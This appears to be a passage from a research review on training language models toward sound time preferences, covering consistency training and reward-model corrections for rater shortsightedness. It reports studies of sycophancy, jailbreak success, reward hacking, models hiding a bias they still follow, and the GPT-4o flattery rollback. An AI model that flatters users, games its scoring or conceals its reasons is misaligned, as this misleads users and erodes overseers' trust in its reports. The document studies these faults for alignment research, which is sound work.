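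Training on the game also changed the agents' behaviour in a simulated market with two sellers, where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. Under a prompt that encouraged competition, two GPT-4o agents settled on prices above the competitive price, two rational agents set prices scattered around it, and two moral agents often priced slightly below it. This shows that the effects can carry over to a different kind of task, but three runs per pairing give little evidence of how reliably they do.

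Without fine-tuning, two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, played almost exactly like a rational agent. Newer models may therefore lack some of the faults that Lu and colleagues trained out of GPT-4o, which is a reason to measure a model's discounting before trying to correct it.

### Risk attitudes and simulated citizens

Liu and colleagues used DPO to train two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, to match the risk attitudes of the people they were asked to play. They had the model classify each of 400 invented personas as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. For a risk-seeking persona, the preferred answer might be that risky bets feel thrilling, and the rejected answer that lower-risk options are usually better.

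The test used new personas and a different task. The models chose between gambles and certain sums, and Liu and colleagues fitted three parameters of prospect theory to the answers. Each parameter moved in the intended direction for all four types of persona in both models, a total of 24 comparisons. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed.

Many of the shifts were tiny, however. The parameter $\alpha$ describes attitudes to gains, and a value above 1 means a taste for gambling. For Llama, it stayed between 1.21 and 1.22 for every type of persona, including one exemplified by a careful accountant who avoids speculative investments. The parameter for losses responded more, rising from 0.32 to 0.55 for the cautious type, but any value below 1 still means that a loss weighs less than an equal gain. Training on statements moved the models' choices in the right direction,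 but not to a sensible level. For time preference, training on sentences such as "I like to plan ahead" might make a model somewhat more patient, but it could not be expected to produce a rate of 5%.

Mazeika and colleagues trained on the choices themselves in an experiment they call utility control. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to have the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people selected to represent the population. A larger Llama model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, and six of them voted on each question. The questions asked which of two outcomes was preferable, from a list of 373. If a share $p$ of the citizens preferred outcome A, the loss was

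$$-p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

The first loss term is lowest when the model's probabilities match the vote. A second term penalised changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to protect its other abilities. After training on about 10,000 questions, the model agreed with the majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%. The test questions paired outcomes from the same list as the training questions, and each outcome had appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test measures generalisation to new pairs more than to new subjects. Mazeika and colleagues also found less political bias after training, which they take as evidence of broader generalisation.

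Probabilities would work well as training targets for time preference. Someone who discounts at 5% a year only slightly prefers 105.10 dollars in a year to 100 dollars now, and a target near one half represents this better than a firm "later".

The simulated citizens are a less suitable target. Mazeika and colleagues told them to take their personal biases into account, so if they voted on money and delay, they might well imitate human impatience, and the training would then copy it into the model. Voting itself doesn't introduce present bias if each voter is consistent, because such voters give the same answer to the near and distant versions of an offer, and the vote shares therefore stay the same. Adding up the utilities of people with different discount rates does produce present bias, as Jackson and Yariv showed.

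### From forecasts to discount rates

Fine-tuning can change economic choices at low cost, and a few hundred examples may be enough for a large effect. This probably holds for time preference too, but success is harder to measure there. Gao and colleagues could compare their model's forecasts with actual returns, whereas no later event will reveal that a discount rate of 5% a year was right, so the developer has to choose one. A dataset labelled at 50% a year would be just as consistent, and a model could learn it just as well, so high accuracy on the labels would show only that the model had adopted the developer's choice.

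One way to reduce this problem is to state the rate in the prompt and vary it. If a user's savings earn 5%, she should wait a year for 110 dollars rather than take 100 today. If she is paying 12% on a debt that the money would clear, the 110 dollars is worth only 98.2 today, so she should take the 100. Both questions have a correct answer once the prompt states the rate, so the developer can teach the method without imposing one rate on every user. Lu and colleagues did something similar by stating the moral agent's weight in its prompt, though they kept it at 0.5. A developer must still decide what the model should do when the user mentions no rate, and asking for one may be better than assuming 5%.

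The dataset should also include payments that might not arrive. If 110 dollars in a year has a 90% chance of being paid, its expected value today is 94.3 dollars, so the correct choice is to take 100 dollars now. A model trained only on guaranteed payments could learn to wait for unreliable ones. The dataset should include deadlines too, since 110 dollars in a year can't pay a bill due in six months.

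At any constant discount rate, whether 5% or 50%, the near and distant versions of an offer should get the same answer if the payments are certain and the user's circumstances stay the same. A developer can therefore train a model to answer both versions the same way without labelling the better option.

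## Training objectives that penalise inconsistent answers

A preference reversal shows only when two answers are compared, because each can look sensible alone. Someone might reasonably take 100 dollars today over 110 in ten days, but wait for the 110 if both payments were a year later. Training on labelled choices treats each answer separately, so the developer has to decide which one is right. Consistency training instead penalises the difference between the answers. This requires no discount rate, so it also doesn't determine how patient the model will be.

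Researchers have tested consistency training on flattery, demographic bias and attempts to trick models into harmful answers. None of the experiments below measured a discount rate, so they are indirect evidence about time preference.

### The loss for a pair of questions

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f(x,\tau_1),\, f(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

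Here $x$ is a question, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two versions of it that should receive the same answer, such as two wordings. The function $f$ gives the quantity the developer wants to match across versions, such as the probability of an answer or the model's internal activations. The distance $d$ measures the mismatch, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over many questions and versions.

For time, the two versions can be the same offer with both payments delayed by a further time $T$. Let $p_x(s)$ be the probability that the model chooses the larger-later option when the sooner payment is due after a delay $s$. A time-shifted loss is then

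$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\big[\big(p_x(0) - p_x(T)\big)^2\big]$$

This adaptation is an illustration, and none of the works described here tested it. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists "temporal variants" among the related inputs that a consistency objective could cover, but its case studies concern other problems, such as flattery and factual contradictions.

The model makes both choices on the same day, so this loss enforces stationarity rather than time consistency. For an agent that keeps notes, the developer would need a different pair of choices, with the same payment dates but made on different days.

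The pairs also have to expose the bias. For a beta-delta chooser, one version has to start today, because a pair starting in 30 days and in 365 days would show no gap. The hyperbolic chooser with the Kirby control group's rate switches about 23 days before the first payment, so one version has to start sooner than that and the other later.

Some pairs of prompts should not receive the same answer. If a user's rent is due on Friday, money today is worth more to her than the same sum in a year, and training a model to ignore that difference would make its advice worse. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should change the answer, and applied their consistency objectives only where it should not. A developer correcting temporal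 biases would likewise have to identify pairs where a deadline or the risk of non-payment should change the answer, and exclude them from the consistency objective.

### Where the two answers meet

Suppose a model chooses the larger, later payment with probability 0.30 when the earlier payment is due now, and 0.80 when both are distant. If the loss is the squared gap between these probabilities, it starts at 0.25, and training can reduce it by raising the first probability or lowering the second. If both moved equally fast, they would meet at 0.55. But both answers come from the same weights, so changing one usually changes the other. The loss is zero wherever they meet, whether at 0.10 or 0.95.

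A one-sided target removes this freedom. The developer records the distant probability before training and trains only the near answer to match it, using the loss

$$-0.8\log p_x(0) - 0.2\log\big(1 - p_x(0)\big)$$

which is lowest when $p_x(0)$ is 0.80. This treats the distant choice as the better guide to what the chooser wants, as economists often do. The opposite target is just as easy to set up, and it would make the model impatient about distant payments too.

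Training has a different effect again if it compares sampled answers instead of probabilities. In one of the scoring rules that Pres and colleagues describe, a pair of answers scores 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. If the model's probabilities of waiting are 0.30 for the near choice and 0.80 for the far one, its two sampled answers differ 62% of the time. Raising the near probability to 0.80 lowers this only to 32%, because a model that waits four times out of five still sometimes gives two different answers. The penalty disappears only when the model always gives the same answer. If training could adjust the two probabilities independently, this model would end up always waiting, because its average probability of 0.55 is above one half. A model that started at 0.10 and 0.60, with an average of 0.35, would end up always taking the early payment.

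Majority voting has a similar effect. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, asked models the same question in four to fifteen formats and trained them towards the majority answer in every format. Across 11 datasets, this raised agreement between formats by 11.6% on average, while an older method that pulls the outputs for all formats towards their average lowered it by 0.4%. The majority method also improved task scores, because the answer a model gives most often tends to be correct.

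That advantage needn't carry over to choices about time, where the majority answer depends on which starting dates the developer includes. Suppose the hyperbolic chooser is offered 100 dollars on a starting date or 110 dollars ten days later. With starting dates 0, 7, 14, 30 and 90 days away, it takes the smaller sum in three cases out of five, so the training target becomes "sooner". If the developer replaces the 14-day start with one of 180 days, the target becomes "later".

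A constant answer also satisfies any symmetric version of the loss. A model that always waits has a gap of zero, and so does one that always takes the early payment or always answers A. To prevent such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues recommend training on an ordinary objective at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}$$

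The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts in the training objective. The ordinary part of the objective could be a set of labelled choices, including one between 100 dollars today and 100 dollars tomorrow, which a model that always chooses to wait gets wrong.

### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a one-sided method that much of the later work builds on. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and saved its responses, half of them with written reasoning. They then added text in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer, and fine-tuned the model to give the saved response anyway. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. As a control, they trained other copies of the model on its own responses to the unaltered questions.

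The table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it towards that answer. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The test questions came from datasets not used in training.

| Bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
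| Prompt includes an example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training against one bias reduced others by an average of 16 points, or 37%. The control accounts for about five of those points, so the consistency objective seems to contribute about eleven. The benefit ranged from 33 points for "Are you sure?" to two for option order.

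Chua and colleagues suggest that option-order bias barely changed because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. Time-shifted pairs also lack such text, since the word "today" is part of the offer and the model needs both dates to work out the delay. If this explanation is right, the option-order result is a better guide to time preference than the average.

Copying a whole response can also carry over the wrong dates. The response to the distant version of an offer might include the explanation "110 dollars in 375 days is worth the extra ten-day wait", which would be false if the model repeated it about a payment due in ten days. A developer would have to correct the dates in every saved response or train on the choice alone.

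### Matching internal activations

Irpan and colleagues proposed activation consistency training in 2025. The developer matches the model's residual stream on the altered prompt to its residual stream on the clean one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, give the loss for one pair as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x) - h^{0}_{\ell,t}(x_0)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

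where $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ on the altered prompt $x$. The target $h^{0}$ comes from the original model on the clean prompt $x_0$ and stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. According to Imran and colleagues, Irpan's group found that this method and the copying of responses reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by similar amounts. Copying responses did more against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what it should refuse.

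The two prompts in a time-shifted pair might both end with "Which do you choose?" Training the model to match its activations on that question across the two prompts would discourage it from carrying forward the information that one payment is due today. That could stop its choice from reversing between the prompts, but the model might need the same information later to check whether the money arrives before a bill.

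*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two components inside each layer. One version matches the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the other matches activations in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Averaged over five open models, matching attention left 2% of the original bias on a held-out sycophancy test, and matching the feed-forward block left 19%. Both did much better than copying responses.

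Transfer between problems was less predictable. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B against one problem at a time and tested it on others. In the table, lower numbers are better. Sycophancy is the share of the original bias that remains, and jailbreaks are the share of attacks that succeed. Frustration is a rating from 0 to 10 of how distressed the model's replies sound after repeated rejection. Prefill is the increase in harmful compliance when an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

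| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy, matching the feed-forward block | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks, copying responses | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration, copying responses | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not reduce jailbreaks in this model. Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Time-shifted training could fail in a similar way. A model that learns to disregard how soon a payment is due might also disregard how soon a bill is due. The developer couldn't tell this from the time-shifted pairs alone and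 would have to test the model on choices with deadlines.

### Matching the rate of a choice

Imran and colleagues found a side effect of training models to copy whole responses, which they call obfuscation. Models that still followed the bias after this training were less likely to acknowledge it. The clean response never mentions the biasing text, so the model learns not to mention it either. In the time-shifted case, the equivalent would be a model that still takes the 100 dollars because it is immediate but no longer gives that as its reason, which would make the remaining present bias harder to spot.

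Their alternative, rate matching, looks only at how often the model makes a particular choice. The developer samples many responses to each version of a question and trains the model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(c - p)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the response makes the choice in question and 0 if it doesn't. The rate $p$ is how often the model makes that choice on the version in training, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is how often it does so on the reference version.

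If the model waits in 0.30 of its responses to the near offer and the reference rate is 0.80, a response that waits gets a reward of $0.5 \times 0.7$, or 0.35, and one that takes the money now gets −0.15. The rewards shrink as the near rate approaches 0.80, where they reach zero. A symmetric objective can instead use the mean rate over all versions as the reference, here 0.55. Waiting then gets a reward of 0.175 on the near offer and −0.05 on the distant one. The symmetric objective needs no clean prompt, and a developer could include a whole range of starting dates.

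Imran and colleagues trained two models on questions that included an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them for five other biases on much harder questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and copying responses reduced the untrained biases by similar amounts. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching reduced the average of the untrained biases, because copying responses made the model much more likely to defend a wrong answer planted in its own earlier turn. Copying responses worked better on the bias used in training. Rate matching also preserved the model's tendency to mention the untrained biases, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained one less often.

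Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, whereas copying responses needed at least 2,000. But rate matching took a lot of computation, because Imran and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each version of each question.

A time-shifted version would probably need the optional anchor reward, which Imran and colleagues left switched off. The near and distant answers share weights, so training the near one can also move the distant one, which serves as the reference. If the distant rate slipped from 0.80 to 0.50, the near rate would fall too. The anchor reward discourages this by pulling the reference back towards its starting value. Imran and colleagues didn't need it because they picked the suggested wrong answer at random, so the reference had no particular direction to drift in. In the time-shifted version, one option is always the later payment, so a general drift towards impatience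 or patience is quite possible.

### Equalising rewards across prompts

Demir and colleagues worked on a model in ordinary training with a reward model. They began with a small Qwen3 model that they had first fine-tuned on text without references to people. When they trained it to earn higher rewards, its answers became more helpful, but they also came to differ more between otherwise identical prompts about men and women or about black and white people. One of their remedies adds a penalty on the difference in average reward:

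$$\frac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward of the model's responses to one prompt, and $\mu'$ is the average for its counterpart. Comparing rewards has an advantage over comparing words, because two responses can give the same advice in different sentences.

This penalty could miss the bias completely for time-shifted offers. A reward model might give 1 point for taking the money in the near version, 1 point for waiting in the distant one, and nothing for the other choices. A language model that always reversed its choice in this way would average 1 on both prompts, so the penalty would be zero.

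Demir and colleagues raised a related concern. Reward models learn to rank responses to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts may not share a scale. The improved version of their method therefore compares both sets of responses under the same prompt. It takes a response to the counterpart prompt, swaps the words that refer to gender or race, and scores the result as if the model had written it for the original prompt. A version for time would change the dates instead. "Wait for the 110 dollars in 375 days" would become "Wait for the 110 dollars in ten days", and the reward model would score it as a response to the near offer.

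This test detects the reversal. Under the near prompt, the model's own responses always take the money and average 1 point, while the rewritten distant responses always wait and average 0. As long as the reward model scores the two choices differently, the averages match only when the language model waits equally often on both versions. The test works even though the reward model in this example is present-biased.

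Other language models judged whether open-ended answers treated the groups alike, and they rated the improved version highest. All four objectives that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. The objective that matches the probability of each next word under the two prompts did well on multiple-choice tests but considerably worse on open-ended answers. If time preference behaves similarly, a model could stop reversing its preference between 100 and 110 dollars while its written financial advice still favoured immediate payoffs.

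### Making an impatient model consistent

A model that halves the value of money for each month of delay prefers 100 dollars to 190 dollars a month later, whether the earlier payment comes now or in a year. Its time-shifted loss is zero, so this loss alone does not push the model to change its preference. Africa and Mani warn that consistency training can even strengthen a fault that is already stable.

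The study fine-tuned open models to show one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, for a total of 602 runs. For the two methods that train on clean and altered prompts, the table shows the change in the rate of misbehaviour in percentage points, with each figure averaged over 20 runs.

| Fault built into the model | Matching activations | Copying responses |
|---|---|---|
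| Gaming the scoring of a task | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The increase for activation matching in the last row is fairly reliable, since only two of the 20 runs reduced the fault. The increase for copying responses could be chance, because seven of the 20 runs reduced it.

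The last row seems to contradict Chua and colleagues, who cut sycophancy sharply with the same method of copying responses. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually answered well when the user suggested nothing, so its saved responses were good examples. The models built to confirm wrong answers often behaved that way even on prompts without a suggestion, and the training copied the fault to prompts that had one.

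They also propose that consistency training weakens faults that vary with the prompt and strengthens those that stay the same. To test this, they compared the training answers that an 8B and a 70B model produced for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for gaming the score as for sycophancy. This is only indirect support, because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to different prompts. All the faults were also artificial, so impatience inherited from human text might respond differently to this training.

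By this account, consistency training should reduce present bias, which changes with the starting date, but might preserve or strengthen general impatience. A model could easily have both. Suppose it waits for the 190 dollars with probability 0.10 when the offer starts now and 0.30 when it starts in a year. Training it to copy its distant answers raises the near probability to 0.30, which removes the difference, but the model still refuses an excellent offer 70% of the time. Rewarding agreement between sampled answers would push both probabilities towards zero, so the model would pass any test for reversals but be more impatient than before.

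Pres and colleagues acknowledge Africa and Mani's result but still argue for training models to be consistent. They say that many faults can't be seen in single answers, and that it is often easier to state how two answers should relate than to write the correct answer to each. They also hope that training on some consistency relations will teach models to satisfy others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, and the mixed transfer that Gautam and colleagues found is a reason to doubt this hope. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they warn that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it ought to respond to context.

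The two positions are compatible if the developer doesn't rely on consistency alone. Suppose the developer labels the near offer "later" and adds the time-shifted loss:

$$-\log p_x(0) + \lambda\big(p_x(0) - p_x(T)\big)^2$$

The combined loss is lowest when both probabilities are 1. The label corrects the impatience, and the consistency term extends the correction to the distant version, which needs no label. The developer has to choose a discount rate for the labelled offers, but could then use a smaller labelled set and many unlabelled pairs.

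The order of training may also matter. Africa and Mani advise developers to remove stable faults before applying consistency training. In their experiments with Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but hardly changed it (−0.2) in the versions already trained as assistants. They attribute the difference to training on human feedback. That protection may not extend to impatience, since a model could have acquired impatience from human ratings.

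They also recommend testing for unrelated harm after consistency training. The average compliance score on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Checking only for preference reversals would not reveal this.

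## Correcting a reward model for raters' shortsightedness

If a model learned its impatience from human ratings, further training on similar ratings could undo a correction made only to the model. A developer could instead correct the reward model, which turns the ratings into training scores. The right correction depends on what is wrong with the ratings.

### Three causes of rater myopia

Rater myopia, the tendency to give an answer's immediate appeal more weight than its later consequences, can have three causes. Suppose a user is struggling to repay a loan. One answer recommends a payment holiday, and another recommends a tighter budget, which would leave the user better off in a year. A rater prefers the payment holiday.

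The rater may know that interest builds up during the holiday but give next year's debt too little weight. She may not know about the interest. Or she may know as much as anyone could at the time, but the better answer depends on whether this user will keep to a budget, which nobody can tell for several months.

A statistical correction works only when raters give later consequences too little weight. Their ratings then contain some information about later value, which the developer can scale up. A rater who doesn't know about a later cost counts it as zero, and no multiplier will change that, so she needs better information. If raters were asked too early to judge the outcome, the developer has to ask again later or show them what happened.

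### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably increased sycophancy further, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

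OpenAI's deployment process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the users' reactions and released it. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared much of the weakness of the new training signal.

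Earlier that week, OpenAI wrote in its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. OpenAI does not explain in either post how it would measure that satisfaction.

The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can push a deployed model in a harmful direction, but weaker evidence about why. Users may have cared too little about the future, failed to foresee what flattery would do, or clicked before it had any effect. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and because it made several changes at once, we don't know how much the clicks alone contributed.

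### Setting beta to 1

To correct misplaced weight, a developer can borrow the present-bias factor $\beta$ from the beta-delta formula and write a rating $R$ as

$$R = v_{\text{now}} + \beta\,v_{\text{later}}$$

Here $v_{\text{now}}$ is the answer's immediate value and $v_{\text{later}}$ is its later value after ordinary discounting. The developer estimates $\beta$ from the raters' behaviour, then scores answers with $\beta$ set to 1. The table shows a case where the raters' $\beta$ is 0.5.

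| Answer | Immediate value | Later value | Raters' score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: payment holiday | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| B: tighter budget | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |

A reward model fitted to the uncorrected ratings will score A half a point higher than B. Under the usual formula for comparisons, this means raters pick A about 62% of the time. After the correction, B scores one point higher than A. The correction removes only present bias and leaves any general impatience in the discounted later value.

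A low weight on later effects is sometimes justified. A rater who expects only half of users to follow through on an answer has a good reason to halve its later benefits, and setting $\beta$ to 1 would then overrate B.

The developer also needs a fairly accurate estimate of $\beta$. Suppose the developer knows the immediate values and calculates each later value by subtracting the immediate value from the rating and dividing the result by $\beta$. The correct $\beta$ gives later values of 2 for A and 5 for B. An estimate of 0.8 gives about 1.3 and 3.1, so A still scores slightly higher overall, as it wrongly does for any estimate above 0.75. An estimate that is too low inflates later benefits and magnifies noise. At 0.25, a random error of half a point in a rating shifts the corrected score by two points.

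This correction is an illustration. A brief search found no reward model that adjusts for how raters weigh time, though one may exist. Recent methods correct other biases, and the closest parallel is a correction for raters' tendency to favour longer answers. The method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) starts with an ordinary reward model, fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, and uses the curve to reduce the bias. The relation is close to linear for short answers and flattens for longer ones. Estimating $\beta$ would be similar, except that a program can count the words in an answer but can't determine the answer's later value from its text.

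Other methods don't target time either. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, split the reward into a few active factors to suppress misleading cues such as length and style. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) deals with several shortcuts that reward models learn from preference data, including sycophancy. Sycophancy overlaps with raters' shortsightedness because agreement pleases people immediately, but penalising it doesn't give answers more credit for their later benefits.

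*BiasReducer* (2026) offers a more adaptable approach. It edits a trained reward model, without retraining it, along internal directions that represent chosen attributes of an answer. A developer could try adding immediate appeal as an attribute and reducing its weight. Halving the immediate values in the example gives A 2.5 points and B 3, which are half the corrected scores, so the ranking is correct. This would work only if the reward model already represented later value. A model trained on the judgements of people who could not foresee consequences might not represent it.

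### Inferring preferences from a biased chooser

Researchers had built time bias into models of human choice well before these reward models. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred a simulated person's preferences from her route across a small grid of restaurants. In one case, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but turns into a donut shop on the way. Each restaurant gives her one utility on arrival and another a step later, much like the two parts of a rating, and she discounts both hyperbolically.

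An example with invented numbers shows how this produces her route. Let $k$ be 1 per step. Donuts are worth 4 on arrival and −2 a step later, while the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 6 a step later. When the donut shop is six steps away and the cafe nine, Alice values the donuts at 0.32 and the cafe at 0.55, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, she values the donuts at 3 and the cafe, still three steps away, at only 1.2.

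Evans and colleagues worked backwards from the observed route to the preferences and biases that could explain it. They considered many combinations of utilities, discount rates and amounts of random error, both for people who foresee their own reversals and for people who don't. They calculated how likely the observed route was under each combination, and used this to assign each explanation a probability.

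In Evans and colleagues' main test of preferences, the simulated person ate donuts in two episodes out of three. The algorithm still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and could account for the third episode only as noise. When the researchers showed the same episodes to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the cafe.

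These results are modest. A probability of 0.59 is not far from even, and with a margin of error of seven points, the human verdict could be a tie. Agreement with human observers also doesn't prove that the inferred preferences are true. In another experiment, participants weren't told whether the person knew which restaurants were open, and they explained her route by false beliefs or a simple preference more often than by temptation. So even in this simple setting, people found it hard to tell whether she was giving too much weight to immediate reward or didn't know which restaurants were open.

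Ratings would give such an algorithm less evidence. Alice's change of direction suggests that she had planned to eat elsewhere, but a rater who clicks on the payment holiday leaves no record of an earlier plan.

### Why the same ratings fit different values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make the general objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

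Observing her in more situations doesn't solve this, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Someone who pursues a goal sensibly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and consistently acts against it, and the two descriptions are about equally complex.

Their theorems concern actions, but ratings have the same problem, even if we accept the narrow formula with $\beta$. If the immediate values are again 3 and 1, raters' scores of 4 and 3.5 fit a $\beta$ of 0.5 with later values of 2 and 5, but they fit a $\beta$ of 1 with later values of 1 and 2.5 equally well. In the second case, the raters are unbiased and the payment holiday really is the better answer. The ratings depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the later value, so collecting more of them would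 not show which $\beta$ is correct.

Even knowing $\beta$ exactly would not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume that the observer knows the person's discount function and has unlimited data on her behaviour. They prove that in nearly all environments with a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the person but gives an exponential discounter a different best plan. The result holds whenever the two discount the first step into the future differently, and setting $\beta$ to 1 changes that discount from $\beta\delta$ to $\delta$.

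A single rating can be similarly ambiguous. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, an answer worth 3 now and 2 later gets a score of 4, and so does an answer worth 4 now and nothing later. Their corrected scores are 5 and 4, but the developer can't tell the two cases apart from the rating alone. This ambiguity won't always lead to a wrong choice, but the developer still needs some information about how an answer's value divides between now and later.

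Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any such inference needs "normative assumptions", which cannot come from observation. The beta correction depends on at least one such assumption, that raters who give later effects less weight are making an error rather than expressing what they value.

### Data that could separate value from bias

The developer could ask raters to score the immediate and later effects of each answer separately, and then give an overall rating. In the example, they would give the payment holiday 3 for immediate effects and 2 for later ones, and the budget 1 and 5. Combined with the overall ratings of 4 and 3.5, the scores for each answer imply a $\beta$ of 0.5. The developer could also skip this estimate and train the reward model on the sum of the two separate scores.

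This method relies on raters using the same scale for both questions. If they discount distant benefits when they score them, they might report later values of 1 and 2.5, and their $\beta$ would appear to be 1. Thinking about the later effects could also change the overall rating. And a rater who can't foresee the interest on a loan will score later effects inaccurately however the developer words the question.

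Raters can also be given comparisons where the developer already knows which answer is better and states all the consequences. For example, one answer could save the user 100 dollars today and the other 150 dollars in a month, with both savings certain. A rater who prefers the first is probably giving the delay too much weight. To separate present bias from general impatience, the developer would also need versions in which both savings are in the future.

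Spelling out the consequences matters because mistaking poor foresight for discounting can lead to strange conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

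Shah and colleagues tested the use of known answers with simulated choosers in small grid worlds. A neural network first learned how the choosers plan from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtained when it acted on the inferred rewards. The last two columns come from networks that instead assumed a fixed kind of chooser.

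| Simulated chooser | Planning learned from known rewards | Assumed noisily rational | Assumed optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, doesn't foresee reversals, noisy | 98.5% | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| Hyperbolic, doesn't foresee reversals, no noise | 91.1% | 74.4% | 86.4% |
| Sees only nearby rewards, no noise | 81.0% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| Average of twelve kinds | 89.5% | 79.7% | 67.0% |

Known answers helped most with noisy hyperbolic choosers, who are probably the closest to human raters. But the network's inaccuracy hurt its performance. When the hyperbolic choosers had no noise, an exact planning algorithm with no model of their bias reached 96.1%, better than the network that had learned the bias. The same algorithm reached only 47.7% when those choosers were noisy.

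The method also assumes that people plan the same way in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. A rater may be patient about a stranger's savings but easily swayed by a flattering answer, and a $\beta$ estimated from questions about money would then capture little of the shortsightedness in their ratings.

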